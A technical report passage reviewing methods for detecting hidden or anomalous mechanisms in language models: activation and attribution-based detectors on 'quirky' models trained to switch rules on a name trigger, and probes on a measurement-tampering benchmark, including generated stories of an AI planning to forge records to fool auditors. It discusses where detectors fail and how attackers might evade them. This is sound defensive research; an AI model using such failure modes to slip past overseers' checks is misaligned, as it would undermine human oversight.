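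They trained the probes in seven ways. Over eleven datasets, the detector's average AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 depending on the method, and the five methods that used Alice's labels averaged 0.94. They left out the population dataset because all of its easy examples have the label "true", so a probe can't learn anything from them. With ordinary logistic regression, the detector scored 0.94 on addition, 1.000 on every other arithmetic task, 0.999 on sentiment, 0.997 on hemisphere and 0.993 on NLI. It scored lowest on capitals (0.85), SciQ (0.83) and authors (0.78), three datasets on which the models did not behave very differently under the two names. Performance did not vary much among the eight base models.

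Differences between layers could plausibly reveal Bob's rule. Mallen and colleagues found that probes in the middle layers tended to track the correct answer whichever name was in the prompt, while probes in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. When Bob's answer is wrong, the middle and late layers may therefore indicate opposite answers, which should rarely happen on Alice's easy questions.

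This cannot be the whole explanation, because the layers do not conflict when the two rules give the same answer. If the rules agreed on half of Bob's questions, and a detector caught every conflict but performed at chance on the rest, its AUROC would be about 0.75. Scores close to 1 mean that the vectors also separated Alice's examples from Bob's when the rules agreed.

### Reading the name from the activations

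The detector may well be responding to the name itself. Every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so the trusted activations would have varied very little along any direction that encodes the name. A prompt with "Bob" would shift the activations along that direction, and the Mahalanobis distance magnifies shifts in directions of low variance, as it did for the point (0, 1.5). A detector that works this way could score perfectly on the benchmark without detecting any change in how the model reaches its answer.

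Johnston and colleagues introduced the larger set of names for this reason, and it often made the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations much less accurate. EleutherAI also ran the original probe-based detector on the new data. This detector did significantly worse too, even though a good probe for the correct answer should ignore the name.

A version of the objection could still apply to the new design. The detector had not seen the test names before, but the model had learned during fine-tuning which type each name belongs to. The model has to represent a name's type to choose a rule, and a detector might respond to that representation even when it has little effect on the answer. The results on modular addition are consistent with this. Johnston and colleagues report that Mistral largely failed to learn different behaviour for the two types of name on this task, yet activation-based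 detectors separated them almost perfectly. Alternatively, Mistral may have partly computed Bob's rule without the result reaching its output.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the overseer wants to find out. An overseer looking for a hidden trigger would find it useful to know that the model distinguishes two kinds of input. But an overseer checking whether a particular answer came from a different process would get a false alarm each time the model detected the trigger but did not act on it.

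### Mistral 7B: activations against rephrasing

With the larger set of names, the results on Mistral 7B vary widely between datasets. The table gives the aggregated LOF score on activations, the score for iterative rephrasing and the margin between them. The last column gives the quantum entropy score, which is offline and so isn't directly comparable with rephrasing. All values are AUROCs reported by Johnston and colleagues, except the margins, which are calculated by subtraction.

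| Dataset | LOF on activations | Rephrasing | Margin | Quantum entropy (offline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.544 | +0.455 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.496 | +0.503 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.576 | +0.417 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.591 | +0.408 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.681 | +0.306 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.426 | +0.420 | 1.000 |
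| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.298 | +0.360 | 0.975 |
| SciQ | 0.619 | 0.405 | +0.214 | 0.637 |
| NLI | 0.513 | 0.532 | −0.019 | 0.814 |
| Mean | 0.846 | 0.506 | +0.340 | 0.936 |

On the four arithmetic tasks and on population, activation detectors were nearly perfect and rephrasing did far worse. The two can't be compared on squaring, because the Mistral tables list neither a plain activation detector nor rephrasing for that task.

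The activation detector beat rephrasing by wide margins on sentiment and SciQ partly because rephrasing tended to rank normal examples as more anomalous than the anomalous ones. With its ranking reversed, rephrasing would have scored 0.702 on sentiment, above the activation detector's 0.658, and 0.595 on SciQ, compared with 0.619. An overseer could not have known to reverse the ranking, so the activation detector's practical advantage is real, but it doesn't show that the activations contained a stronger signal. On hemisphere, rephrasing would score only 0.574 when reversed, still well below the activation detector.

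The comparison is more informative on questions where the two rules agree. EleutherAI reports that LOF scored 0.999 on addition, 0.980 on population and 0.828 on hemisphere for these questions. Over the nine datasets, LOF averaged 0.841 and rephrasing averaged 0.482. In these datasets, the activations indicated which kind of name was in the prompt even when the answer was the same for both kinds.

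On NLI, activations had no such advantage. LOF was close to chance whether the rules agreed (0.525) or disagreed (0.494). Rephrasing scored 0.899 when the rules disagreed, much better than LOF, but had no advantage when they agreed. This is the clearest case on Mistral of an output-based detector finding something the activation detector missed.

On SciQ, LOF had an AUROC of 0.619 on all the questions, but 0.520 where the rules agree and 0.296 where they disagree. An overall AUROC can be higher than both because it also compares Bob's examples from one group with Alice's from the other. Within each group, LOF performed at about chance or much worse, so its overall AUROC is weak evidence that it detected Bob's rule. The quantum entropy score, by contrast, had an AUROC of 0.539 where the rules agree and 0.881 where they disagree.

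The choice of distance also mattered on some datasets. According to EleutherAI, the aggregated Mahalanobis distance scored 0.988 on hemisphere, compared with 0.846 for LOF. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the top principal components lowered its hemisphere score to 0.754, but raised its scores on sentiment from 0.687 to 0.760 and on NLI from 0.568 to 0.673. No online score was best on every dataset, and an overseer has to choose one in advance.

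Access to the test data helped most where the online scores were middling or poor. Quantum entropy scored 1.000 on hemisphere, 0.975 on sentiment and 0.814 on NLI, compared with 0.846, 0.658 and 0.513 for LOF. Combining layers also helped, since quantum entropy averaged only 0.746 across single layers on sentiment. Johnston and colleagues report lower averages for the other offline methods, with 0.828 for the likelihood ratio and 0.778 for the Gaussian mixture. Both are below the 0.846 average for LOF, which didn't use the test data. At layer 19, the likelihood ratio scored 0.955 on population and 0.980 on hemisphere, but only 0.501 on NLI and 0.396 on SciQ.

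Anomaly scores based on normal activations also seem to have been more useful than a probe for false statements. Johnston and colleagues trained such a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements and used its output as the anomaly score. It did well on population (0.912) and hemisphere (0.842), where Bob's rule leads to false beliefs about cities, but scored 0.408 on addition. Its overall average was 0.642.

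### Two discrepancies in the record

EleutherAI's first post gives an average score of 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, while the later paper by Johnston and colleagues gives 0.816. The post's figure is the mean of the nine aggregated scores it lists by dataset. The paper leaves those entries blank. The scores it does print have a mean of 0.757 when averaged across layers and 0.836 at the selected layer, matching neither published average. 0.816 is the figure to use because the paper is later and more formal, but it is unclear how that figure was calculated. Both sources give 0.846 for LOF.

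The sources also disagree about what data the offline detectors used. The paper and EleutherAI's first post describe it as the trusted set plus the unlabelled test set, but EleutherAI's follow-up post describes it as easy normal and easy quirky examples. A detector whose quirky examples were all easy would have had to generalise from Bob's easy questions to his hard ones, whereas one that used the test set could fit the same examples it was scoring. This report again follows the paper's description, under which a score of 1.000 does not show how well the detector would handle a new batch.

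### Llama 3.1 8B

The results on Llama 3.1 8B vary much more. The table gives the aggregated AUROCs that Johnston and colleagues report for the same kinds of activation detector.

| Dataset | LOF | Mahalanobis | Quantum entropy (offline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.919 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
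| Squaring | 0.915 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 0.581 | 0.491 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere | 0.583 | 0.517 | 0.622 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.541 | 0.789 |
| SciQ | 0.572 | 0.365 | 0.386 |
| NLI | 0.558 | 0.532 | 0.571 |
| Mean | 0.762 | 0.741 | 0.791 |

LOF's overall mean of 0.762 combines an average of 0.967 on the five arithmetic tasks with 0.556 on the other five. Compared with Mistral, scores dropped most on population, where LOF fell from 0.987 to 0.581 and the quantum entropy score fell from 1.000 to 0.538. Sentiment was the only non-arithmetic dataset on which using the test data helped much.

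The means for the two models also cover different datasets, because only Llama's includes squaring. On the nine datasets they share, LOF averaged about 0.745 on Llama and 0.846 on Mistral, and the quantum entropy score averaged about 0.767 on Llama and 0.936 on Mistral.

Johnston and colleagues report that Llama had not learned to answer differently under the two kinds of name on the test questions for NLI, SciQ and hemisphere, so its low scores there are not failures of detection. They write that they excluded SciQ and hemisphere for this reason, but both appear in the tables and in the averages. Llama had learned the difference on population and sentiment, and the detectors still mostly missed it. These two cases are the strongest evidence against the activation methods. EleutherAI concluded from its Llama results that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without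 these methods reliably detecting it.

There is no rephrasing score for Llama, so we can't tell whether activations beat outputs there as they did on Mistral. On arithmetic, activations would almost certainly have been ahead unless the output-based detector was nearly perfect. On the remaining tasks, the online activation scores were so close to chance that even a modest signal in the outputs could have matched or beaten them.

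Success also depended on the model in a small experiment with images. EleutherAI used the Mahalanobis distance on activations to detect adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The AUROC was around 0.8 on a standard classifier, depending on the layer, but no better than chance on a classifier designed to resist such alterations.

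## Attribution-based scores

A model's activations reflect everything its layers have computed for an input, including results that don't affect the answer. An activation detector may therefore flag a prompt because the model has represented the type of name in it, even if the name doesn't affect the answer. Attribution-based scores are meant to avoid this by estimating how much each internal component contributes to the answer and flagging inputs for which those contributions are unusual.

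EleutherAI gives another reason to look at how a model's components affect its output. A quirky model might compute both Alice's and Bob's answers on every prompt and choose between them only at the end. Its activations could then be similar whichever name is in the prompt, but removing the components that carry Bob's answer would change the output only on Bob's prompts.

### Estimating the effect of a component

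Activation patching measures a component's effect directly. A researcher replaces one component's activation with another value during a run and records how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes an approximation that takes much less compute.

Let *a* be the component's activation on the input, *a*′ the value that would replace it, and *m* the margin, the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit. The estimated effect of the replacement is

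estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇ₐm

The gradient ∇ₐm gives the rate at which the margin changes as each coordinate of *a* increases. Suppose the activation is (2, 1), the replacement is (1, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.3). The activation changes by (−1, 0), so the estimated effect on the margin is −1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.3) = −0.5. If the margin was 2.2, the replacement should lower it from 2.2 to about 1.7, and lower the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to about 0.85.

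One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all components. Nanda can therefore estimate the effect of every replacement between a pair of prompts with only two forward passes and one backward pass. For GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model, and a 100-token prompt, he calculates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each attention head at each position. A detector that uses stored averages as its replacements can skip one forward pass but, unlike a plain activation detector, still needs a backward pass for each input.

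### Where the estimate fails

The formula treats the rest of the network as linear, so it works best for small changes. When Nanda compared it with activation patching on GPT-2 Small, it was a good approximation for attention head outputs but a bad one for the whole residual stream and the first feed-forward layer. The quirky-model detectors mostly patch attention heads, where the formula is more accurate.

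Even so, the estimate can miss important components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify two causes in *AtP\**, including saturated attention. Suppose a head's attention weight on a token is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) and *s* is 6. The weight is then about 0.998, and the slope of the curve is 0.0025. A replacement that lowers *s* to 0 would reduce the weight by about 0.5, but the linear estimate predicts a reduction of only 0.015. Patching a head's output avoids its own softmax, the function that produces these weights, but the change may still pass through saturated attention in later layers.

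The other cause is cancellation, which can happen when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. A linear estimate that overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, would give a total of 0.01 and make the component look a tenth as important as it is.

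Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the approximation, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin. Only the first coordinate changes in the worked example, so only the curvature along that coordinate matters. If that curvature is 0.6, the correction is +0.3 and the estimated effect shrinks from −0.5 to −0.2. They use the size of the correction relative to the original estimate, here 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, as a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

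The curvature must be calculated for the whole network downstream of the component. Across three model families, Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's local curvature, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. They tested how accurately their correction estimates effects and recovers known circuits, but did not test it on anomaly detection.

Anomaly detection can probably tolerate more error in attribution estimates than circuit tracing can. A detector needs an estimate of a head's effect that differs between normal and anomalous inputs, even if it doesn't match the true effect, so an error that is the same on both does no harm. An estimate that stays near zero on every input because of saturation would be a bigger problem.

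### From effects to an anomaly score

Johnston and colleagues estimated the effect of each attention head in a layer and collected these effects in a vector. Mistral 7B has 32 heads per layer, so the vector has 32 entries, compared with 4,096 for the residual stream. They scored these vectors with the same rules they used for activations, mainly the Mahalanobis distance and LOF.

Suppose that on trusted prompts two heads have average effects of −0.5 and 0.1. The effects are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 0.1. On a new prompt the effects are −0.1 and 0.5. Each is four standard deviations from its average, so the Mahalanobis distance is √(16 + 16), or about 5.7. The detector would flag the prompt even if the model's answer were the same as usual.

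The features also depend on what replaces the activation. Mean ablation replaces a head's activation with that head's average activation. Principal-component ablation moves the activation to the average only along the ten directions in which it varies most.

The difference matters when a head makes opposing contributions. Suppose the activation is again (2, 1), with a gradient of (0.5, −0.3), but the average is (1, 0). Moving the first coordinate to its average has an estimated effect of −0.5, and moving the second has an estimated effect of +0.3. Mean ablation would give only their sum, −0.2. A detector that keeps a separate effect for each direction can detect when both contributions grow but their sum stays the same.

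The gradient norm doesn't require a replacement value for a head's output. It is the length of the gradient, √(0.5² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.58 in the example, and measures how sensitive the answer is to the head, regardless of what the head computed on that input.

Probe shift adds a probe trained on trusted data to predict the model's output from an intermediate layer. EleutherAI's post defines the feature as the estimated effect of an ablation on the model's output minus its effect on the probe's output. If the ablation lowers the margin by 0.5 and the probe's output by 0.4, the probe shift is −0.1. Probe shift might reveal a faulty rule that takes over after the probe's layer, because the output would then depend on the ablated heads differently than the probe does. The later paper by Johnston and colleagues instead describes the feature as how much less accurate an ablation can make the probe. The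 average AUROCs in the two sources are nearly identical (0.853 and 0.852 with LOF), so both probably used the same feature.

### Averages on the quirky models

The table gives the AUROCs that Johnston and colleagues report for LOF with each kind of feature, aggregated over layers. The attribution and probe-shift columns use mean ablation.

| Dataset | Mistral: activations | Mistral: attribution | Mistral: probe shift | Llama: activations | Llama: attribution | Llama: probe shift |
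|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.996 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.919 | 0.896 | 0.928 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 0.963 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.942 |
| Squaring | not given | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.915 | 0.941 | 0.930 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.978 | 0.581 | 0.479 | 0.484 |
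| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.941 | 0.583 | 0.537 | 0.528 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.409 | 0.488 | 0.659 | 0.741 |
| SciQ | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.457 | 0.572 | 0.410 | 0.362 |
| NLI | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.887 | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.541 |
| Mean | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.762 | 0.730 | 0.737 |

On Mistral, attribution averages 0.850 and activations average 0.846, but only the attribution mean includes squaring, an easy task. Over the nine datasets they share, attribution averages 0.837, slightly below activations. The gap is this small only because of NLI. With NLI excluded, activations average about 0.89 and attribution about 0.82.

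On Llama, activations scored higher both with LOF (0.762 against 0.730) and with the Mahalanobis distance (0.741 against 0.639). Access to the unlabelled test data also improved the scores more for activations. According to EleutherAI, the quantum entropy score on Mistral averaged 0.936 with activations, but at best 0.840 with attribution and 0.864 with probe shift.

On modular addition, activations separated the two types of name almost perfectly, although Mistral had largely failed to treat them differently. Attribution scored lower, at 0.885 with LOF, and some versions were at chance, including the Mahalanobis distance on effects joined across all layers (0.483). These lower scores may count in attribution's favour, since features that respond only to differences affecting the answer would be expected to separate the names less well here. However, attribution also scored lower than activations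 on multiplication and population, where Mistral had learned Bob's rule, so the low score on modular addition could instead reflect a weaker detector.

### NLI and sentiment

For Mistral on NLI, LOF scored 0.957 on attribution features and 0.513, close to chance, on activations. EleutherAI's earlier post reports a slightly lower 0.925 for the attribution detector, with 0.930 on questions where the two rules agree and 0.989 where they disagree. The detector did better than rephrasing even on questions where the rules disagree, the only part of NLI where rephrasing worked well. It also beat the quantum entropy score on activations (0.814), although it had no access to the test data.

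Mean ablation with the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.908, and the gradient norm scored 0.936 at the last layer, so the result does not seem to depend on one particular method. Bob's NLI rule depends on a single negation word, so perhaps a few heads that carry information about that word affect the answer much more under Bob's name. None of the experiments tests this explanation, and Llama can't serve as a second test because it had not learned to apply Bob's NLI rule to the hard questions.

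Sentiment on Llama is another exception. It matters more to an overseer because Llama had learned Bob's rule there and the online activation detectors mostly missed it. Probe shift scored 0.741 and attribution 0.659, compared with 0.488 for activations. However, the attribution result depended on the distance measure and the layers used. With the Mahalanobis distance instead of LOF, the same attribution features scored 0.322 when aggregated over layers but 0.809 at the last layer alone. On population, the other dataset where Llama had learned the rule but activations failed, attribution and probe shift were no better than chance. EleutherAI took the sentiment result as evidence that attribution can work where activations do not, but added that it usually doesn't.

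On Mistral, the sentiment result was reversed. Attribution scored 0.432 and probe shift 0.409, so both tended to give Alice's normal reviews higher anomaly scores than Bob's. The problem was with the questions on which the rules disagree, where attribution with LOF scored 0.318 in EleutherAI's first post, compared with 0.534 where the rules agree.

One possible reason is that positive words usually accompany a positive verdict in the easy, trusted reviews. When the two rules give different answers on a hard review, Bob's answer still follows the positive words, while Alice's goes against them. The detector would then correctly identify Alice's answer as arising in an unfamiliar way, but wrongly treat this as a sign of Bob's rule. Christiano has a similar worry about the clever new defence of the diamond, which a detector could flag only because it is unfamiliar.

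### Choice of layer and ablation

Principal-component ablation gave the most consistent results on Mistral. At layer 25, LOF on these features scored 0.978 on NLI, 0.817 on sentiment and 0.702 on SciQ, its lowest score on the ten datasets. No other online detector in EleutherAI's tables scored above 0.7 on all ten. But EleutherAI chose layer 25 using the test labels. When the detector aggregated over layers instead, its sentiment score fell to 0.552.

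Probe shift depended less on the choice of layer. LOF scored an average of about 0.79 on probe-shift features and 0.75 on activations across single layers and the nine shared datasets. Probe shift would therefore be slightly better for an overseer who had to pick one layer without knowing which works best, but it would have no advantage for one who could aggregate over layers.

Another experiment suggests that features based only on attention heads miss relevant information. EleutherAI swapped activations between pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the name was Alice or Bob, and estimated the effect of each connection between components. On several datasets, a connection between the feed-forward blocks of the last two layers appeared to play a large part in switching between the two behaviours. Patching attention heads could not have revealed this connection. The experiment needs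 known examples of anomalous behaviour, so it can't serve as a detector, but it shows that a detector may measure changes in effects in the wrong components.

### Combining the two kinds of feature

Johnston and colleagues compared the performance of detectors across datasets and layers. The AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance on activations and LOF on attribution features had a correlation of 0.60, much lower than the 0.97 between two scoring rules on activations. They also found a number of cases in which detectors using activations performed at chance and those using attribution did modestly better, and far fewer cases of the reverse. If the two kinds of feature fail in different cases, a detector that uses both might work where one of them fails.

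A correlation between AUROCs is only indirect evidence for this, because it compares detectors across datasets and layers rather than on individual inputs. Two detectors with the same AUROC may miss different anomalies.

On Mistral, EleutherAI tried two simple ways to combine activations and effects. One joined them into a single vector before computing the Mahalanobis distance. The other computed a score from each and averaged the two. The table shows six of the datasets.

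| Dataset | Activations alone | Attribution alone | Joined features | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.876 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.815 | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.404 | 0.586 | 0.435 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.548 | 0.599 | 0.549 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |

Neither combination improved on activations alone. Joining the features gave an average of 0.850 and averaging the scores gave 0.843, compared with 0.871 for activations in the same post. Johnston and colleagues also report that combining did not help, but they give no combined scores. Their average for activations is lower, at 0.816.

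Joining the attribution and activation features gave results close to those of activations alone on most datasets, probably because a few dozen attribution effects can easily have little influence among thousands of activation coordinates. Averaging the two scores gave results close to those of attribution alone, probably because the score with the larger numerical range dominates a plain average. The experiments therefore hardly tested whether the two signals complement each other.

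A better test would first convert each score into a percentile among held-out trusted examples, so that both had the same scale. Even if an overseer used the test labels to choose the better of the two LOF scores for each Mistral dataset, the average would only rise from 0.846 to 0.899, still below the 0.936 that activations reached with unlabelled test data. Combining the scores input by input could in principle do better.

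### Adversarial images

EleutherAI also tried attribution-based detection on adversarial images. Activation-based detectors had detected these images on a standard classifier, with an AUROC of about 0.8, but not on a robust one. With principal-component ablation, results on the standard classifier varied greatly between layers. On the robust classifier, the method did slightly better than chance, fairly consistently across layers.

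This result matches the pattern on the quirky models, where a modest signal was sometimes detectable from attributions but not from activations. It is weak support because the advantage is small and there was only one classifier of each type. EleutherAI did not test whether an attacker could create images that also evade the detector.

### Attribution to trusted examples

Keenan and colleagues also detect anomalies by attribution, but they attribute an output to trusted examples instead of to the model's components. If a new input and a trusted example rely on the same mechanism, small changes to the model's weights should make their losses rise and fall together. The new input has no label, so they compute its loss using the model's own prediction as the label.

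Suppose four perturbations change a trusted example's loss by 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.2. A new input whose loss changes by 0.4, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.4 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted example and looks normal, although its changes are twice as large. Another input whose loss changes by 0.1, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.1 has a correlation of 0 and looks anomalous. Keenan and colleagues prefer correlation to covariance because anomalous inputs tend to have unusually variable losses, which can dominate a covariance.

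They argue that a hidden mechanism must depend on weights that can change without much effect on normal predictions, because otherwise it would reduce the model's accuracy on normal inputs and testers would probably notice. Perturbing those weights changes the loss on anomalous inputs but hardly affects the loss on trusted examples, so the correlation between the two losses stays low.

They avoid activations because attackers can craft inputs that produce harmful behaviour while the hidden activations look normal. Attribution patching may share this weakness, because the change *a*′ − *a* in its formula depends directly on the activation. To evade it, an attacker would also have to keep the gradients normal. The quirky-model experiments don't include an attacker who tries to disguise either activations or gradients.

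## Probes against baselines on measurement tampering

The detectors tested on quirky models used a trusted set and, at most, a batch of unlabelled test questions. In measurement tampering, the overseer also has several measurements of every untrusted case. Any of these may be false, but if two measurements of the same outcome contradict each other, at least one must be false. The most successful probe in Roger and colleagues' benchmark gets its training labels from such contradictions.

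In that benchmark, a language model reads a description of some actions and predicts what the measurements will show. The researchers built the tampering into the descriptions, so the model itself doesn't tamper with anything. The detector has to separate real positives from fake ones.

### The four datasets

The diamond-in-a-vault dataset turns ARC's example into short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and then a "robber" each run a few lines of code. Three print statements then measure the highest shine and the highest hardness in the vault (both 5 for a diamond), and whether the vault's text description includes the word "Diamond".

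In one fake positive, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list. It also replaces the vault's shine function with one that always returns 5, and its description function with one that always describes a vault containing a diamond. The robber then removes the last item, the diamond. Only the rock is left, but the rock makes the hardness measurement positive and the replaced functions make the other two positive. If the protector had left the description function alone, the third measurement would have been negative.

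Roger and colleagues generated the programs from 29 easy templates, which never lead to tampering, and 76 hard ones. Trusted programs use only the easy templates. The dataset has eight versions, each of which leaves out a random quarter of the hard templates.

They also excluded from the validation data any program in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. These programs make up half of the generated data. They were left out because an overseer could use either a detector of missing diamonds or a detector of tampering to discourage tampering, and the two detectors disagree on these programs. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a probe can recognise that the diamond is safe despite attempted tampering.

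The second dataset, generated stories, contains stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that must earn a set profit by a deadline. Each story describes the AI's plan but ends before the AI acts on it. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank and examining the transactions. The ground truth is GPT-4's judgement of whether the account would really hold enough money. In one fake positive, the AI plans to forge the website, invent transaction records and imitate the voices of imaginary customers. Some untrusted stories are harder because the AI earns its money by means that resemble tampering, such as hacking, or because outsiders try to make a successful AI look like a failure. All trusted stories are in very simple English.

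The text properties dataset is more contrived. Each prompt contains a passage and a list of conditions, each with instructions for rewriting the passage if it meets that condition. The instructions for the last condition always call for expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. The measurements are GPT-4's judgements of whether the rewritten passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference, and the ground truth is whether the original passage met the last condition. In a fake positive, the passage doesn't meet the last condition but meets others whose instructions call for, say, hopeful anticipation, a discussion of prediction markets and a reference to an action film.

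In the function correctness dataset, the prompt contains a programming problem, five to ten test cases and a Python function. The measurements are the test results, and the ground truth is whether the function is correct. If the only tests are 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, a function that should add *x* and *y* but returns 2*x* passes both and is a fake positive. The tests miss the error even though nothing interferes with them.

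Roger and colleagues chose the smallest model that could predict each dataset's measurements accurately. The table gives fake and real positives as shares of all training examples. Figures that the paper gives as shares of the untrusted set were converted to this basis.

| Dataset | Model | Training examples | Fake positives | Untrusted real positives | Fake positives in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
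| Diamond in a vault | Codegen 350M | 25,000 per version | 8% | 32% | 40% |
| Generated stories | Pythia 1.4B | 3,825 | 13% | 16% | 13% |
| Text properties | MPT 7B | 5,313 | 2% | 20% | 21% |
| Function correctness | Codegen 2B | 113,560 | 4.5% | 36% | 40% |

An appendix gives 2,544 training stories instead of 3,825, without explaining the difference. The validation set for stories has only 675 examples, including about 88 fake positives and 108 real positives. With so few positives, an AUROC of 0.86 has a standard error of roughly 0.03.

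### Two baselines

The simpler baseline fine-tunes the whole model on trusted data to predict whether all the measurements are positive. In the trusted set, this is the same as predicting whether the outcome occurred. The model might therefore learn to recognise either a diamond or programs that produce positive measurements. Both rules fit the trusted data perfectly, so the result depends on which is easier for the model to learn.

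The other baseline is the measurement predictor, a model trained on trusted and untrusted data together to predict each measurement and whether all of them are positive. The baseline score is the probability it assigns to all the measurements being positive. This output-confidence score works if the model assigns lower probability to positive measurements when they depend on tampering.

However, training the predictor tends to make this baseline less effective, because the correct prediction is "all positive" for both real and fake positives. A perfect predictor would give both a probability of 1, so the AUROC would be 0.5. The baseline can work only to the extent that the predictor remains wrong or unsure, mainly on the fake positives.

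Roger and colleagues' predictors of whether all measurements would be positive were far from perfect on two of the datasets, with reported AUROCs of 0.75 on text properties and 0.80 on function correctness. The AUROCs were higher on diamonds (0.93) and stories (0.91). The paper's appendices give 0.96 for diamonds and 0.73 for function correctness, so these figures are approximate.

### Probes on the measurement predictor

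The activation methods keep the measurement predictor's weights fixed and train a linear probe on its hidden vector at the position where it predicts whether all measurements are positive. The methods differ in which examples they train the probe on and how they label those examples.

A probe trained on trusted data learns to predict whether all the measurements are positive, as the trusted fine-tuning baseline does. Both could be tracking either the measurements or the diamond itself, and the predictor's training may make this ambiguity worse for the probe. The model predicts the measurements from its hidden vector, so that vector must contain a direction that tracks them, but a direction that tracks the diamond may be weaker.

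Suppose the hidden vectors have two coordinates. The first is +3 if all the measurements will be positive and −3 if not, and the second is +1 if the diamond is there and −1 if not. Trusted positives and real positives are at (3, 1), trusted negatives at (−3, −1) and fake positives at (3, −1). A probe that scores vectors along the line from the trusted negatives to the trusted positives gives a real positive 3.16, a fake positive 2.53 and a trusted negative −3.16. The fake positive's score is much closer to the real positive's than to the negative's, and a little noise would make many fake positives score higher than the real positives they are compared with.

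Probing after concept erasure (PACE) removes the measurement direction before training this probe. It takes the average vector of the untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive, subtracts the average of the other untrusted examples, and deletes every vector's component along that difference. If the example has four real positives for each fake one, the untrusted positives average (3, 0.6). The untrusted negatives are at (−3, −1), so the deleted direction is (6, 1.6). Along the remaining direction, real and trusted positives score 0.19, trusted negatives −0.19 and fake positives −1.74, so the probe now ranks fake positives far below real ones.

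In the same example, PACE's performance depends on the amount of tampering. If half the untrusted positives were fake, the trusted positives and negatives would be further apart, at 0.49 and −0.49, and the probe would be easier to train. With no fake positives, the deleted direction would be the same as the difference between trusted positives and negatives, so the probe would have nothing to learn. This would explain why Roger and colleagues found that, on diamonds, PACE beat their other probes when there were many fake positives relative to real ones.

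Probing for evidence of tampering trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted examples whose measurements disagree. On the diamonds dataset, the probe is trained on about 5,000 trusted programs and 3,000 untrusted ones. The training data includes no untrusted examples with consistent measurements. The method works if complete tampering resembles partial tampering in the activations, as one might expect of two vault programs that differ only in whether the protector also replaced the description function.

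The dirtiness probe is the closest of the four to anomaly detection. It is trained only on examples whose measurements are all positive, and learns to distinguish trusted ones from untrusted ones. On all four datasets, most of the untrusted positives are real, but the probe can still rank real positives above fake ones if the fake ones differ more from the trusted data.

Suppose a feature never appears among trusted positives but appears in 30% of real untrusted positives and 90% of fake ones. A probe that uses only this feature would score examples with it lower than examples without it. Its AUROC for separating real from fake positives would be 0.80, counting ties as half. If the feature were equally common in real and fake untrusted positives, the probe would still separate trusted from untrusted data but would be no better than chance at telling real positives from fake ones.

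The dirtiness probe uses data in a similar way to the offline likelihood-ratio detector on the quirky models. When two Gaussian distributions have the same covariance, the best classifier between them is linear and ranks points by their likelihood ratio, so under that assumption the two methods would give the same ranking. Unlike the detector, the probe excludes negative cases, which would otherwise look unusual for reasons unrelated to tampering.

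### Exclusion fine-tuning

Exclusion fine-tuning (EFT) changes the model's weights instead of adding a probe. The model continues to learn each individual measurement on all the data. It learns whether all the measurements are positive only from trusted examples and untrusted examples with at least one negative measurement, so the untrusted positives, which include all the tampering that succeeded, are missing from this part of the training. (One sentence of the paper describes the opposite exclusion, but the formula and an appendix both leave out the untrusted positives.)

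The idea assumes that the model computes whether the diamond is present and, separately, whether something has tampered with each measurement. A measurement is positive if either is true. In the data that remain for the combined prediction, all the measurements are positive only when the diamond is present, so the model can ignore signs of tampering when making that prediction. Its combined prediction would then indicate whether the diamond is present.

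EFT fails if the model instead works out each measurement and then checks whether all of them are positive. This computation fits the remaining data equally well, so training creates no pressure to change it, even though it gives the wrong answer on every fake positive.

On diamonds, EFT had an AUROC of 0.89. Training only on trusted data and untrusted negatives, without the extra training on individual measurements, gave 0.90, so Roger and colleagues conclude that the theory behind EFT probably does not explain its success there.

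### Clear gains on diamonds and stories

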